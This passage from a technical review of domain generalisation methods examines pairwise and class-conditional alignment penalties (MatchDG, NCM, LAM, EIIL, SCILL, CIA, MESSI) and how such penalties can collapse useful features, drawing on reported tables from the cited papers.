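The representation $x_1$ satisfies class-conditional invariance exactly. The instrument at the second hospital reads one unit higher than the one at the first, but the patients there have true values one unit lower in both classes, so the differences cancel. A threshold of 1.5 on $x_1$ classifies every training example correctly. In the test environment, $x_1$ equals $x_c$, and only a quarter of class 1 lies above 1.5, so accuracy falls to 62.5%. Any threshold between 1 and 2 fits the training data, but the best of these reaches only 75% test accuracy.

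The difference $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $x_c$ and scores 100% in all three environments. But it violates class-conditional invariance, because the mix of stable features within each class changed between the training environments. A pairwise penalty therefore favours $x_1$, the wrong representation. The average squared difference between same-class examples from the two training environments is 2/3 for $x_1$ and 5/3 for $x_c$. The classification loss does not help either, because in the pooled training data $x_1$ leaves a gap of one unit between the classes and $x_c$ leaves no gap.

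Mahajan and colleagues prove that class-conditional invariance gives a classifier that generalises if each class's stable features have the same distribution in every environment. The theorem behind CIA relies on a similar assumption.

### The slab experiment

Even when this condition holds, a network may not learn the stable feature. Mahajan and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with two features. The stable feature ranges from −1 to 1 and is divided into seven slabs with alternating labels, so a classifier needs six boundaries to use it. This feature predicts the label 90% of the time in every environment. The spurious feature is linear, positive for class 1 and negative for class 0, so a classifier needs only one boundary. In some examples, the spurious feature is instead near zero and carries no information about the label. The first training environment has no such examples,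 but they make up 10% of the second and all of the test environment.

The table gives average accuracy over ten random seeds. Class-conditional CORAL matches feature statistics within each class, and the last method pairs examples from the same slab.

| Method | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.0 | 57.6 |
| Random same-class matching | 96.1 | 59.5 |
| Class-conditional CORAL | 96.0 | 64.7 |
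| Matching on the true stable feature | 97.8 | 77.8 |

A classifier that used only the linear feature would score 95% in the second training environment, and one that used both features perfectly would score 99%. ERM and the two same-class methods therefore learned very little about the slabs. The difference between ERM and random matching in the test environment is within the noise, since the standard deviations across seeds were 6.6 and 3.5 points.

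Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the network learns the linear feature first because it is simpler, then keeps it because it can satisfy the alignment constraint. The network only has to shift each class's distribution along the linear feature until the environments match. The shift is small, since each class's average linear feature value is only a tenth lower in the second environment than in the first. This resembles the case in the two-feature model where the cue weakened but did not reverse.

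The choice of λ probably also contributed. Mahajan and colleagues selected it by validation accuracy in the training environments, where the linear feature works well. For class-conditional CORAL, this procedure selected 0.1, the smallest value they tried.

The 77.8% may also be partly due to how the researchers formed the pairs. They matched examples by slab alone, and 10% of the labels disagree with their slab, so about 18% of the pairs would have opposite labels. The linear features in those pairs would usually have opposite signs too, so the penalty would discourage use of the linear feature much more strongly than it does with same-class pairs.

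### Matching objects instead of classes

The slab result suggests pairing examples with the same stable features. Mahajan and colleagues call a set of such examples an object. Photographs of one person from several angles show the same object, as do an image and its rotated copy. Their objective keeps the pairwise penalty but applies it only to examples from different environments that show the same object.

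Mahajan and colleagues prove that even knowing the class, environment and object of every image does not determine the stable features, because different definitions of them can produce exactly the same data. In their causal model, a function $g$ gives an object's stable features, $x_c = g(o)$. A second function turns $x_c$ into the label, and a third combines it with environment-dependent features to produce the image. A different $g$ can give the same data distribution if the other two functions are adjusted to compensate. Deliberately changing the environment does not resolve the ambiguity. Some of it is harmless, since doubling $x_c$ and halving the classifier's weight on it leaves every prediction unchanged. Mahajan and colleagues therefore aim for a representation that stays the same when an object appears in another environment, and use the classification loss to keep it informative.

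Most datasets do not record objects, so their method, MatchDG, has to guess which examples match:

1. It pairs each example at random with examples of the same class from other environments.
2. It trains a network with a contrastive loss, using these matches as positives and examples of other classes as negatives.
3. Every few passes through the data, it replaces each example's matches with the nearest same-class examples from other environments, as measured by the current embeddings. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until training converges.
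4. It computes a final set of matches and trains a classifier on the classification loss plus λ times the distance between matched embeddings.

The first three steps leave out the classification loss so that it cannot interfere with the matching. They rely on the assumption that stable features differ less within a class than between classes. The counterexample violates this assumption because two class 1 examples can be three units apart while examples of different classes are very close together. Mahajan and colleagues note that moving the classes further apart restores the assumption without fixing class-conditional matching. If every positive $x_c$ rises by more than 1.5, every negative one falls by the same amount, and the training offsets increase by that amount too, a midpoint threshold on $x_1$ still scores 62.5% in the test environment.

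Mahajan and colleagues checked the matches on handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), each rotated by several angles. Each angle is an environment, so the correct match is the same image at another angle. The table shows how often the nearest match was correct and how often the ten nearest included the correct one.

| Embeddings | Digits, nearest | Digits, top ten | Clothing, nearest | Clothing, top ten |
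|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.8% | 48.8% | 2.1% | 11.1% |
| MatchDG | 28.9% | 64.2% | 17.9% | 43.1% |
| MatchDG, started from correct matches | 47.4% | 83.8% | 56.2% | 87.2% |

MatchDG found many more correct matches than ERM, but most of its nearest matches were still wrong. Even when it started from correct matches, it replaced about half of them.

Better matches also gave better accuracy. For models trained on digits rotated by 30 and 45 degrees, accuracy on digits at 0 and 90 degrees was 59.7% with ERM, 63.8% with random same-class matching, 69.7% with MatchDG and 80.4% with the correct matches. With five training angles, the gap between ERM and correct matching was only 3 points. Rotation is unrelated to the label here, so these results show better generalisation to new angles but don't show that matching removes a spurious feature.

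Results were mixed on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where the training data do contain a spurious cue. Mahajan and colleagues created it by shifting every healthy training image downwards. MatchDG beat ERM when RSNA was the unseen environment (58.2% to 55.1%) but did worse than ERM when CheXpert was (59.0% to 60.9%). Mahajan and colleagues suggest that variability within the data sources explains this. Another likely reason is that every healthy training image was shifted in the same way, so two training images of the same class never differed in their shift. Random matching and MatchDG therefore had no same-class pairs from which to learn to ignore it.

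### Pairs that differ only in the spurious feature

A more direct approach is to collect or create the missing counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the spurious feature. For instance, a gull photographed on a lake and the same gull pasted into a forest differ only in background, so any difference between their embeddings comes from the background.

Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, study how many pairs a linear classifier needs. If $\delta_j$ is the difference between the two inputs in pair *j*, the classifier treats them alike when its weights θ satisfy

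$$\theta^{\top}\delta_j=0.$$

In the two-feature model, a clean pair has $\delta = (0, x_s - x_s')$, so the constraint sets $w_s$ to zero and does not restrict $w_c$, however noisy the stable feature is. With more spurious features, each clean pair removes one direction as long as its difference is independent of the other pairs' differences, so removing 20 spurious dimensions takes only 20 such pairs.

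Imperfect pairs also differ in stable features, and requiring exact agreement within many such pairs would remove those features too. Noisy counterfactual matching (NCM), the method Bai, Ji and colleagues propose, therefore collects the differences within pairs in a matrix and finds the *r* directions that account for most of their variation. It removes these directions from every input and then trains a classifier by ERM. If *r* is too small, some spurious directions remain, and if it is too large, the classifier loses stable ones.

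For logistic regression, they prove that if the errors in the pairs are small enough,

$$L_{\text{test}}\le L_{\text{train}}+\|\theta\|\left(\frac{2\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sigma_s-\sigma_{s+1}}\,\|\varepsilon\|+\sqrt{\lambda_{s+1}}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the matrix of errors in the pairs, $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the clean differences, and $\lambda_i$ measures the test environment's shift in its *i*-th strongest spurious direction. *s* is the smaller of *r* and the number of spurious directions. The last term accounts for spurious directions that NCM did not remove. The fraction accounts for bad pairs, and it grows when the clean differences barely cover one of the spurious directions. The result assumes a linear causal model in which the environments differ only in spurious features.

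In a synthetic test with 20 spurious dimensions, 20 clean pairs were enough to match the accuracy of a classifier trained on the test environment. Accuracy stayed the same at the lowest of three noise levels but fell at the other two. With 100 pairs, the best *r* was about 20 when there was little noise and slightly larger when the pairs were noisier.

Bai, Ji and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on frozen embeddings from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. They gave NCM and MatchDG the same three kinds of pairs: random same-class pairs, nearest neighbours and counterfactual pairs. The Waterbirds column is from a version of the dataset with only 240 images in the minority group.

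| Method and pairs | Colored MNIST, test | PACS, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.3 | 93.7 | 78.1 |
| MatchDG, random | 12.0 | 49.7 | 0.9 |
| MatchDG, nearest neighbour | 21.7 | 95.3 | 41.1 |
| MatchDG, counterfactual | 18.1 | – | 53.6 |
| NCM, random | 17.6 | 65.3 | 26.9 |
| NCM, nearest neighbour | 64.9 | 95.3 | 52.1 |
| NCM, counterfactual | 69.3 | – | 81.2 |

Random pairs were far worse than no pairs on PACS and Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, nearest neighbours also did much worse than ERM, probably because the nearest image of the same class often shows a different bird. According to the paper's text, random pairs work well on Colored MNIST and nearest neighbours fail on PACS, but its figures contradict both claims. With counterfactual pairs, NCM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 3.1 points higher than ERM's, but accuracy on data like the training set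 fell from 88.5% to 86.4%.

### Matching only what the class uses

MatchDG remained below ERM on Waterbirds even with counterfactual pairs, so good pairs alone are not enough. Its distance penalty covers the whole embedding, including features that matter only to other classes. If a pair shows the same dog on a beach and on grass, a feature that detects water will differ between the two images. The penalty will weaken that feature, although the network may need it to recognise boats.

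Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Domain Generalization via Logit Attribution Matching*, avoid this by weighting each difference. For a pair $(x, \tilde x)$ of class *y*, logit attribution matching (LAM) adds the penalty

$$\sum_i W_{iy}^2\,\big[f_i(x)-f_i(\tilde x)\big]^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the *i*-th feature and $W_{iy}$ its weight in the logit of class *y*. If the dog logit gives the water feature no weight, its difference costs nothing. If it gives the feature a large weight, training can lower the penalty by reducing that weight or by making the feature more stable.

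Gao and colleagues created the pairs by cutting objects out of photographs with a semi-automatic tool and replacing the background with black or another image's background. This took about three seconds per image. For NICO, a dataset of animals and vehicles in varied settings, they made 20 pairs per class, about 5% of the training data. They used the same share for ImageNet-9, which has nine classes and a test set with randomly swapped backgrounds. They used the same pairs for MatchDG as for LAM, and no pairs for ERM.

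| Dataset and network | ERM | MatchDG | LAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, vision transformer | 85.3 | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| ImageNet-9, ResNet-50 | 78.5 | 74.2 | 81.7 |
| NICO, vision transformer | 94.9 | 94.6 | 96.9 |
| NICO, ResNet-50 | 86.1 | 73.9 | 87.6 |

With ResNet-50 on NICO, MatchDG scored more than 12 points below ERM. LAM beat ERM in all four cases, although the edited images account for some of the gain. On ImageNet-9 with the transformer, adding images with random backgrounds to the training set gave 89.8%, so LAM's penalty contributed only 1.4 points of its 5.9-point gain. Increasing the share of images with pairs from 5% to 100% raised LAM's accuracy from 91.2% to 92.8%.

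LAM also works with crude editing. Its accuracy on ImageNet-9 was 89.4% when an older segmentation network cut out the objects, and 89.2% when Gao and colleagues used rectangular boxes, which leave some background around the object. LAM with boxes beat ordinary training on carefully cut images with black backgrounds, and Gao and colleagues report this as a win over carefully cut images in general. However, their table shows that ordinary training scored slightly higher than LAM with boxes when the carefully cut images had random backgrounds. Pairs made by cropping, scaling and flipping gave LAM only 84.8%, just below ERM, because these edits mostly leave the background in place.

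### Inferring missing environments

When environment labels are missing, Correct-N-Contrast uses a first network's mistakes instead, and CIA-LRA uses local pairs in a graph. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed a more general method, EIIL, in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020). EIIL trains a reference model, usually by ERM, and freezes it. It then splits the training data into two environments that violate the invariance condition as strongly as possible, as measured by the IRM penalty, and trains a new model with an invariance penalty on those environments.

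Suppose the reference model for Waterbirds uses only the background. The strongest violation comes from putting all the birds shown on their usual background in one environment and all the exceptions in the other. Birds shown on a lake are then all waterbirds in the first environment and all landbirds in the second. In the two-feature model, this split gives cue strengths of 1 and −1, the case in which pairwise alignment worked well.

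Inferred environments can be more useful than recorded ones. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two recorded training environments, whereas splitting the examples by whether colour matches the label would give 100% and 0%. Inferring that split depends on a reference model that uses only the spurious feature. If the model also uses stable features, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel cannot guarantee that the inferred environments violate invariance as strongly as possible, although their method, EIIL, still worked on Waterbirds.

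In practice, the split is far from perfect. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2024) used EIIL to divide validation data for model selection. Within a class, the share of minority examples differed between the two environments by an average of 28.7 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect split. A penalty on class means grows with the square of this difference, so its signal is about 8% as strong as with a perfect split.

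### Two criteria for inferred groups

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) proposes two conditions that inferred groups must meet. The first, falsity exposure, requires that if a spurious feature, or a combination of them, has the same relation to the label in every group, it carries no information about the label in the data as a whole. Otherwise a model can use it and still satisfy the invariance constraint. The second, label balance, requires the same class proportions in every group.

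EIIL can fail the first condition when there are two spurious features. Suppose a digit's colour predicts its class better than a patch in the image does, and the two are independent within each class. When the colour and patch indicate different classes, a reference model that uses both predicts the class indicated by the colour, so EIIL separates the images by whether the colour matches the label. The patch then predicts the label equally well in both groups, so an invariance penalty does not penalize a model for using it.

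Chen, Xiong and colleagues propose SCILL, which divides the data by the reference model's predictions until those predictions no longer reveal the label within each group, then reweights the examples to balance the classes. They tested both kinds of groups with two alignment penalties: the KL penalty of PGI and class-conditional maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two distributions. The first two columns of results are for digits with a colour and a patch, where the best possible classifier without spurious features scores about 75%. The last column is for HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the number of shared words no longer shows whether one sentence implies the other.

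| Groups and penalty | Digits, settings chosen on training-like data | Digits, settings chosen on test-like data | HANS, settings chosen on training-like data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.6 | 54.5 | 64.9 |
| EIIL, MMD | 51.4 | 65.1 | 63.2 |
| EIIL, KL | 51.1 | 64.3 | 65.6 |
| SCILL, MMD | 59.8 | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| SCILL, KL | 62.5 | 67.3 | 68.6 |

Alignment across EIIL's groups was hardly better than ERM when settings were chosen on training-like data. On the digits, IRM reached only 50.7% even with the true majority and minority groups, so errors in EIIL's inferred groups do not explain the weak result there. IRM reached 61.1% with groups based on the true values of both cues.

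The evidence for label balance is less direct for same-class alignment, because the proof concerns IRM-type constraints and the reported tests that removed the reweighting also used IRM. Without reweighting, IRM's accuracy on the digits fell from 62.5% to 51.0%. Same-class penalties already allow class proportions to differ, so they may need reweighting less.

### What wrong groups do to the penalty

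If the groups are unrelated to the spurious feature, an alignment penalty suppresses the wrong feature or nothing. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes checking for this by measuring how much information each input feature carries about the assigned environment. The paper treats the penalty as inoperative if no feature carries at least 0.05 nats.

That is true for a penalty on class means, but a pairwise penalty still discourages variation within each class. In the two-feature model, that variation came mainly from the noisy stable feature.

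Groups that follow a stable feature are worse, and they can pass the same check. Suppose a method splits each class at the median of the stable feature, as if separating gulls from pelicans. With noise variance 1, the average of that feature differs between the groups by 1.6. The penalty on class means becomes $2.5\,w_c^2$ and doesn't penalize the cue at all, so comparing means loses its usual advantage.

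A reference model's errors can produce such groups, because the model may misclassify an image for reasons other than the background. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* that errors also reflect wrong labels and difficult examples. Their method, CHORD, uses several pretrained networks to generate candidate splits and tests each one in the embeddings of the model being corrected. The test reduces the features that separate the two halves of a class and checks for examples that were closer to another class but are now closer to their own. CHORD uses these examples to retrain the classifier head, so it does not test whether better groups would improve an alignment penalty.

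No method can infer useful groups without some assumption about what is spurious. Bai, Ji and colleagues give an example with two features, one that causes the label and one caused by it. The data alone can't show which to keep. *ProME* (2026) infers environments from how embeddings develop during training, and it also acknowledges the need for extra information or an explicit bias. It builds the environments without group labels but still uses a validation set with labelled groups to repair the classifier and choose settings.

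## How alignment collapses useful features

Correct environments and well-chosen groups do not remove the main cost of pairwise alignment, which is that it also penalises variation within a class. If the embeddings of a class have mean $\mu_1$ and variance $V_1$ in environment 1, and mean $\mu_2$ and variance $V_2$ in environment 2, the average squared distance between examples from the two environments is

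$$\mathbb{E}\|z_i-z_j\|^2=V_1+V_2+\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2.$$

The penalty can reach zero only if both variances are zero, so it pushes the representations of gulls and pelicans together even when the two species are equally common at the lake and in the forest.

### What an embedding can lose

Researchers use the word "collapse" for several kinds of damage. Variation within a class can disappear, so that a gull and a pelican get the same embedding. The embeddings can also span fewer dimensions. Or the classes can merge, so that waterbirds and landbirds get the same embeddings.

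Merging classes directly harms the trained task, but losing variation within a class does not, because a classifier head can still be perfect when each class collapses to its own point. The harm appears in transfer, when a new head trained on the frozen embedding cannot distinguish gulls from pelicans because the original task put them in the same class.

Losing variation from the embedding can help or harm the network in new environments, depending on what that variation encoded. Suppose the bill and the feet each identify a waterbird in the training images, and the embedding keeps only the feet. Training accuracy stays the same, but the network fails when tall grass hides the feet. Losing a dimension that encoded the background helps, because alignment is meant to remove such spurious features.

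Several measures track these losses. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, use two variances. With *m* classes of *n* examples each, class means $\mu_c$ and overall mean $\bar\mu$, they are

$$V_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{c}\sum_{z\in c}\|z-\mu_c\|^2,\qquad V_{\text{between}}=\frac1m\sum_c\|\mu_c-\bar\mu\|^2.$$

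A within-class variance of zero means that all embeddings in a class are identical, and a between-class variance of zero means that all classes have the same mean. For embeddings of length 1, the two variances add up to at most 1, so a higher variance within classes lowers the maximum possible variance between them.

Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the embeddings use. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, compute it from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of a matrix of network outputs:

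$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 2.2.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on frozen embeddings to find out what information they contain. An environment probe predicts where an image came from, and a finer-label probe predicts a label such as the species within a class.

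This invented example shows why one measure is rarely enough. Each embedding has up to three coordinates, each +1 or −1, for the class, the species within the class and the background. All eight combinations are equally common. Both probes make predictions within a single class, so guessing is 50% accurate.

| Embedding contains | Within-class variance | Between-class variance | Effective rank | Background probe | Species probe |
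|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class, species, background | 2 | 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Class, species | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Class, background | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Class | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Species | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| All three, divided by 10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

The second and third rows have identical variances and effective ranks, and only the probes show that the second is the intended result of alignment and the third is a failure. In the last row, both variances are tiny even though the embedding has lost no information. Low within-class variance is therefore a sign of collapse only when between-class variance has not fallen with it.

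### Why each class ends up at one point

Contrastive losses normalise the embeddings, which rules out shrinking, but their minimum still removes all variation within a class. Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, prove this for a broad family of losses. For an anchor *z*, a positive $z^+$ and *k* negatives, these losses have the form

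$$\psi\big(z^{\top}z_1^--z^{\top}z^+,\ \dots,\ z^{\top}z_k^--z^{\top}z^+\big),$$

where ψ is strictly convex and increases with each argument. The usual softmax loss with negatives is one example.

Because ψ is convex, the average loss is at least the loss at the average similarities. The average similarity between an anchor of class *y* and a negative of class *c* is $\mu_y^{\top}\mu_c$, which depends only on the two class means, so spreading a class around its mean does not lower it. The similarity to the positive cannot exceed 1. These facts give a lower bound on the loss that contains only class means, and an encoder reaches the bound if it maps each class to a single point of length 1. Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues also show that the best class means do have length 1, provided the embedding dimension is at least the number of classes minus one.

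The same effect is easier to see in the attraction between positives. If embeddings have length 1, two random examples of a class have an average similarity of $\|\mu\|^2 = 1 - V$, where $\mu$ is the mean embedding of the class and $V$ is its variance, so maximising the similarity removes the variance. This also happens when positives come only from other environments. The average similarity between two environments is $\mu_1^{\top}\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the class means in each. It equals 1 only if the means coincide and have length 1, which requires all the embeddings of the class to be the same.

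When the classes are equally common, their points spread out as evenly as possible. Graf and colleagues described this arrangement for the supervised contrastive loss in an earlier result that Lee, Oh and colleagues cite. With *m* classes, every pair of points has a similarity of −1/(*m* − 1), and the points occupy *m* − 1 dimensions. For the seven classes of PACS, a fully collapsed embedding would have an effective rank of 6, even if it had 512 dimensions.

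These proofs assume that training can set each embedding freely. They locate the minimum but do not show how close a real network gets to it in a limited number of steps.

### When a self-supervised term prevents collapse

Self-supervised losses such as SimCLR's pair each image only with other views of itself, so they do not pull different images together. Lee, Oh and colleagues analyse the combined loss

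$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{sup}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{self}}$$

for *m* balanced classes of *n* images. In both terms, the denominator includes the other images of the anchor's class.

To see when collapse stops being the best solution, start with every class at one point and move its images slightly apart. The supervised term now loses some similarity between positives, which raises the total loss at a rate proportional to 1 − α. But the anchor has also become less similar to the other images of its class in the denominator, which lowers the loss. With $E=\exp\big(\tfrac{m}{(m-1)\tau}\big)$, the rate of this second effect, on the same scale, is

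$$p=\frac{(n-1)(E-1)}{n(E+m-1)}.$$

Spreading the images lowers the loss when *p* is greater than 1 − α, or equivalently when

$$\alpha>\frac{mn-1+E}{n(m-1+E)}.$$

Lee, Oh and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to avoid collapse at the minimum. Since *p* is always below 1, the supervised loss alone (α = 0) collapses every class at any temperature.

The threshold for α depends heavily on the temperature τ. With ten classes and many images per class, α must exceed 0.549 at τ = 0.5 and 0.804 at τ = 0.9. At the common setting of τ = 0.1, with 200 images of each class in a batch, α = 0.005 is enough. A plain distance penalty has no denominator to push images of a class apart, so lowering a temperature cannot prevent collapse.

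Passing the threshold rules out exact collapse but can leave very little variation. Lee, Oh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at τ = 0.1, then froze it and trained linear classifiers for eleven other datasets. The table shows the within-class variance on the training classes and the accuracy after transfer.

| α | Within-class variance | Average of eleven datasets | Bird species | Food |
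|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.00 | 36.05 | 57.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.16 | 35.45 | 59.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06 | 38.48 | 60.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.36 | 36.46 | 62.72 |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.06 | 30.40 | 62.02 |

Moderate variation gave the best average, and near-collapse lowered it by only about one point. The drop from each dataset's best α was larger in some cases, at 2.4 points for bird species and 4.7 for food. At α = 1 the network trained without labels, so its much lower average may reflect the lack of labels as well as excess variation.

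Near-collapse may have done little harm because of the projection head. Lee, Oh and colleagues measured variance at the head's output but discarded the head before transfer, and the encoder may have kept more variation. Methods such as Correct-N-Contrast and CIA align the encoder's own output, so they may lose more than this experiment shows.

The experiment also did not involve a spurious feature or an unseen environment. However, Lee, Oh and colleagues cite Xue and colleagues (2023), who found that gradient descent on a related loss can merge subclasses and suppress class-relevant features that are harder to learn. If this also holds for their loss, training with labels could discard the bird's shape in favour of an easier background cue, which would matter in a new environment.

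### How classes merge

Contrastive losses keep classes apart when all of them are common, but when some are very rare, minimizing the loss can map several classes to the same point. Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues prove this for data with one common class and several equally rare ones, once the imbalance passes a threshold that depends on the loss function and the number of negatives per anchor.

Suppose the images fall into three classes, with 98% landbirds, 1% gulls and 1% pelicans. A gull's negatives are landbirds 99% of the time, so the loss on a gull is low if its embedding points away from those of the landbirds. The same holds for pelicans. Gull and pelican embeddings therefore both end up opposite the landbirds, with too few gull–pelican comparisons to separate them.

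Distances between individual pairs of class means are a better test of whether rare classes have merged than average accuracy or variance. A classifier that called every gull a pelican would lose only one point of average accuracy while getting no gulls right. Within-class variance is zero at this minimum whether or not the rare classes have merged, and between-class variance can stay well above zero while two class means coincide.

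A distance penalty can merge classes without any imbalance, because it never compares examples of different classes.

### Collapse in CIA

Wang and colleagues observed a collapse of this kind with CIA on their four-class synthetic task. Their network had a single layer, so they could separate the parts of the embedding that came from the stable and spurious features. After 50 passes through the data, the within-class variance of the stable part fell from 0.061 at λ = 0.05 to 0.039 at λ = 0.1 and 0.011 at λ = 0.5.

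At λ = 0.5, accuracy fell to chance after about 50 passes. By then CIA had removed most of the spurious part, but its penalty had also suppressed the features that should have replaced the spurious cue.

Wang and colleagues then compared CIA with a version that still aligns same-class nodes from different environments, but only if they are direct neighbours in the graph. These results come from 200 passes, presumably also at λ = 0.5.

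| Shift between environments | Pairs aligned | Accuracy | Within-class variance of stable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | All | 0.253 | 0.0003 |
| Concept | Neighbours | 0.354 | 0.2327 |
| Covariate (probably) | All | 0.250 | 0.0002 |
| Covariate (probably) | Neighbours | 0.312 | 0.1699 |

The original table labels all the results "concept shift". The second set is most likely for covariate shift, since the dataset has a version for each kind of shift. Guessing gives 0.25, so aligning all pairs left nothing the classifier could use.

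Wang and colleagues describe this as the collapse of stable features within a class, but the design of the task implies that the classes also moved closer together. The four classes have mean stable features of (±1, ±1), and each feature has a variance of 1 within its class. Before the network mixes neighbours, the variance within classes equals the variance between them in every direction. A single linear layer scales both variances by the same factor. Mixing neighbours changes their ratio, but training has little control over that ratio. A within-class variance of 0.0003 therefore means that the class means were also nearly equal.

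The accuracy shows that the rest of the network did not compensate for this shrinkage by scaling the embeddings back up. Measuring the between-class variance, or training a new probe to predict the class, would show whether the embeddings lost the class information or kept it at a scale too small for this classifier to use.

The comparison also does not establish what caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues attribute it to neighbours having similar stable features, so that aligning them does less damage. But in the synthetic data, a node's features depend only on its class, its environment and independent noise. Same-class neighbours have similar stable embeddings mainly because the network averages over nodes they share. Some of the noise therefore cancels in the difference between their embeddings, which weakens the penalty on the stable part. A smaller λ on all pairs might have had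 a similar effect. Aligning neighbours at a high λ was also not clearly better than ordinary CIA, which reached 37.0% in the main comparison on this task.

Wang and colleagues measured how embeddings change along paths through two real graphs, Cora and Arxiv. The stable features of same-graph nodes differed more as the nodes got further apart, sometimes more than the spurious ones did, which supports aligning nearby nodes. But they took the stable features from a network trained with V-REx, which their own theory shows can rely on spurious features. They acknowledge that this is only an approximation. The decline at high λ seen in the four-class task also occurred on Cora and CBAS, where CIA's accuracy fell at λ = 0.5.

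### Raising the alignment weight on PACS

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues ran a similar test on images, with λ between 0 and 10. Their method, MESSI, has six small networks called experts on top of a shared encoder. A router sets how much each expert contributes to an image's embedding. The alignment penalty compares examples of the same class from two environments within each expert, and gives more weight to environments that use that expert.

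This selectivity might make the sweep a poor guide to ordinary alignment, but the weights are less selective than they sound. If $\rho_i$ and $\rho_j$ are the average shares of a class that the router sends to an expert in environments *i* and *j*, the weight is

$$\sigma(4\rho_i)\,\sigma(4\rho_j),$$

where σ is the logistic function. It equals 0.96 when the expert handles all of both environments and 0.25 when it handles none of either. Every combination of expert, class and environments therefore receives at least a quarter of the maximum weight.

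The penalty itself is an entropic optimal transport distance. It matches examples from distribution *P* in one environment with examples from *Q* in the other through a joint distribution γ, chosen to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma\|z-\tilde z\|^2+\varepsilon\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\gamma\,\|\,P\otimes Q).$$

Without the KL term, the distance would be zero whenever *P* and *Q* were equal, however spread out they were. The KL term is smallest when examples are matched independently of each other, so both terms can be zero only if all the examples sit at one point. The penalty thus encourages collapse as well as agreement between environments, to an extent that depends on ε.

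The table shows results for one split of PACS, but the paper does not identify which one. Discrepancy measures how far apart the environments are within each class. The environment probe also works within classes, and guessing among the three training environments would score 33.3%.

| λ | Discrepancy | Environment probe | Accuracy in unseen environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05475 | 93.42% | 89.24% |
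| 0.001 | 0.02620 | 92.51% | 89.24% |
| 0.01 | 0.02511 | 89.51% | 91.69% |
| 0.1 | 0.02188 | 80.09% | 89.24% |
| 1 | 0.02106 | 75.51% | 84.11% |
| 10 | 0.00107 | 34.62% | 16.14% |

Accuracy peaked at λ = 0.01, 2.45 points higher than without the penalty. At λ = 10 it fell to about the level of guessing, which is 14.3% for seven equally common classes. The environment probe's accuracy also fell to chance at λ = 10, but this isn't a success, because the embedding had lost the class information too.

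At λ = 1, accuracy was 5 points lower than without alignment, yet the probe still identified the environment three times out of four. The penalty had begun to damage features the classifier needed long before it removed the differences between styles. A user who kept raising λ until the probe could no longer identify the environment would have gone far past the best setting.

Changes in discrepancy poorly predicted changes in the probe score or accuracy. Discrepancy halved between λ = 0 and 0.001, while the probe score fell by less than a point. Between 0.001 and 1, discrepancy fell by only a fifth, but the probe score fell by 17 points and accuracy by 5. Shrinking the embeddings could produce this pattern, as may have happened in the distance version of Correct-N-Contrast.

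The collapse at λ = 10 is far too large to be noise. The size of the peak is less certain because it comes from a single split, and the average accuracies at λ = 0, 0.001 and 0.1 are identical to two decimals, which is odd for separately trained networks. The sweep also has no measure of within-class variance, effective rank or finer labels, so it cannot show which features disappeared between λ = 0.01 and λ = 1.

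### Does adding environments remove label information?

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues explain such losses with a theorem. They measure how well an embedding *Z* predicts the label *Y* by the mutual information *I*(*Z*; *Y*), which is zero when *Z* reveals nothing about *Y*. For a set *K* of environments, training maximises

$$I(Z;Y)-\lambda\sum_{i<j\,\in K}I\big(Z;D\mid Y,\,D\in\{i,j\}\big),$$

where *D* is the environment. Each term of the sum is zero exactly when class-conditional invariance holds between environments *i* and *j*. The theorem states that if the best embedding is exactly invariant for every set of environments, adding environments to the set cannot increase its label information.

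Adding environments cannot raise the maximum, because the terms they add to the sum are never negative. Under exact invariance the sum is zero, and the maximum equals the label information.

The theorem does not imply that useful information must shrink, since "cannot increase" includes staying the same. For example, if the bird's shape determines the label in every environment, an encoder that outputs "waterbird" or "landbird" is exactly invariant across any number of environments and keeps all the label information. Whether useful information shrinks depends on whether the environments share a stable feature that predicts the label well enough.

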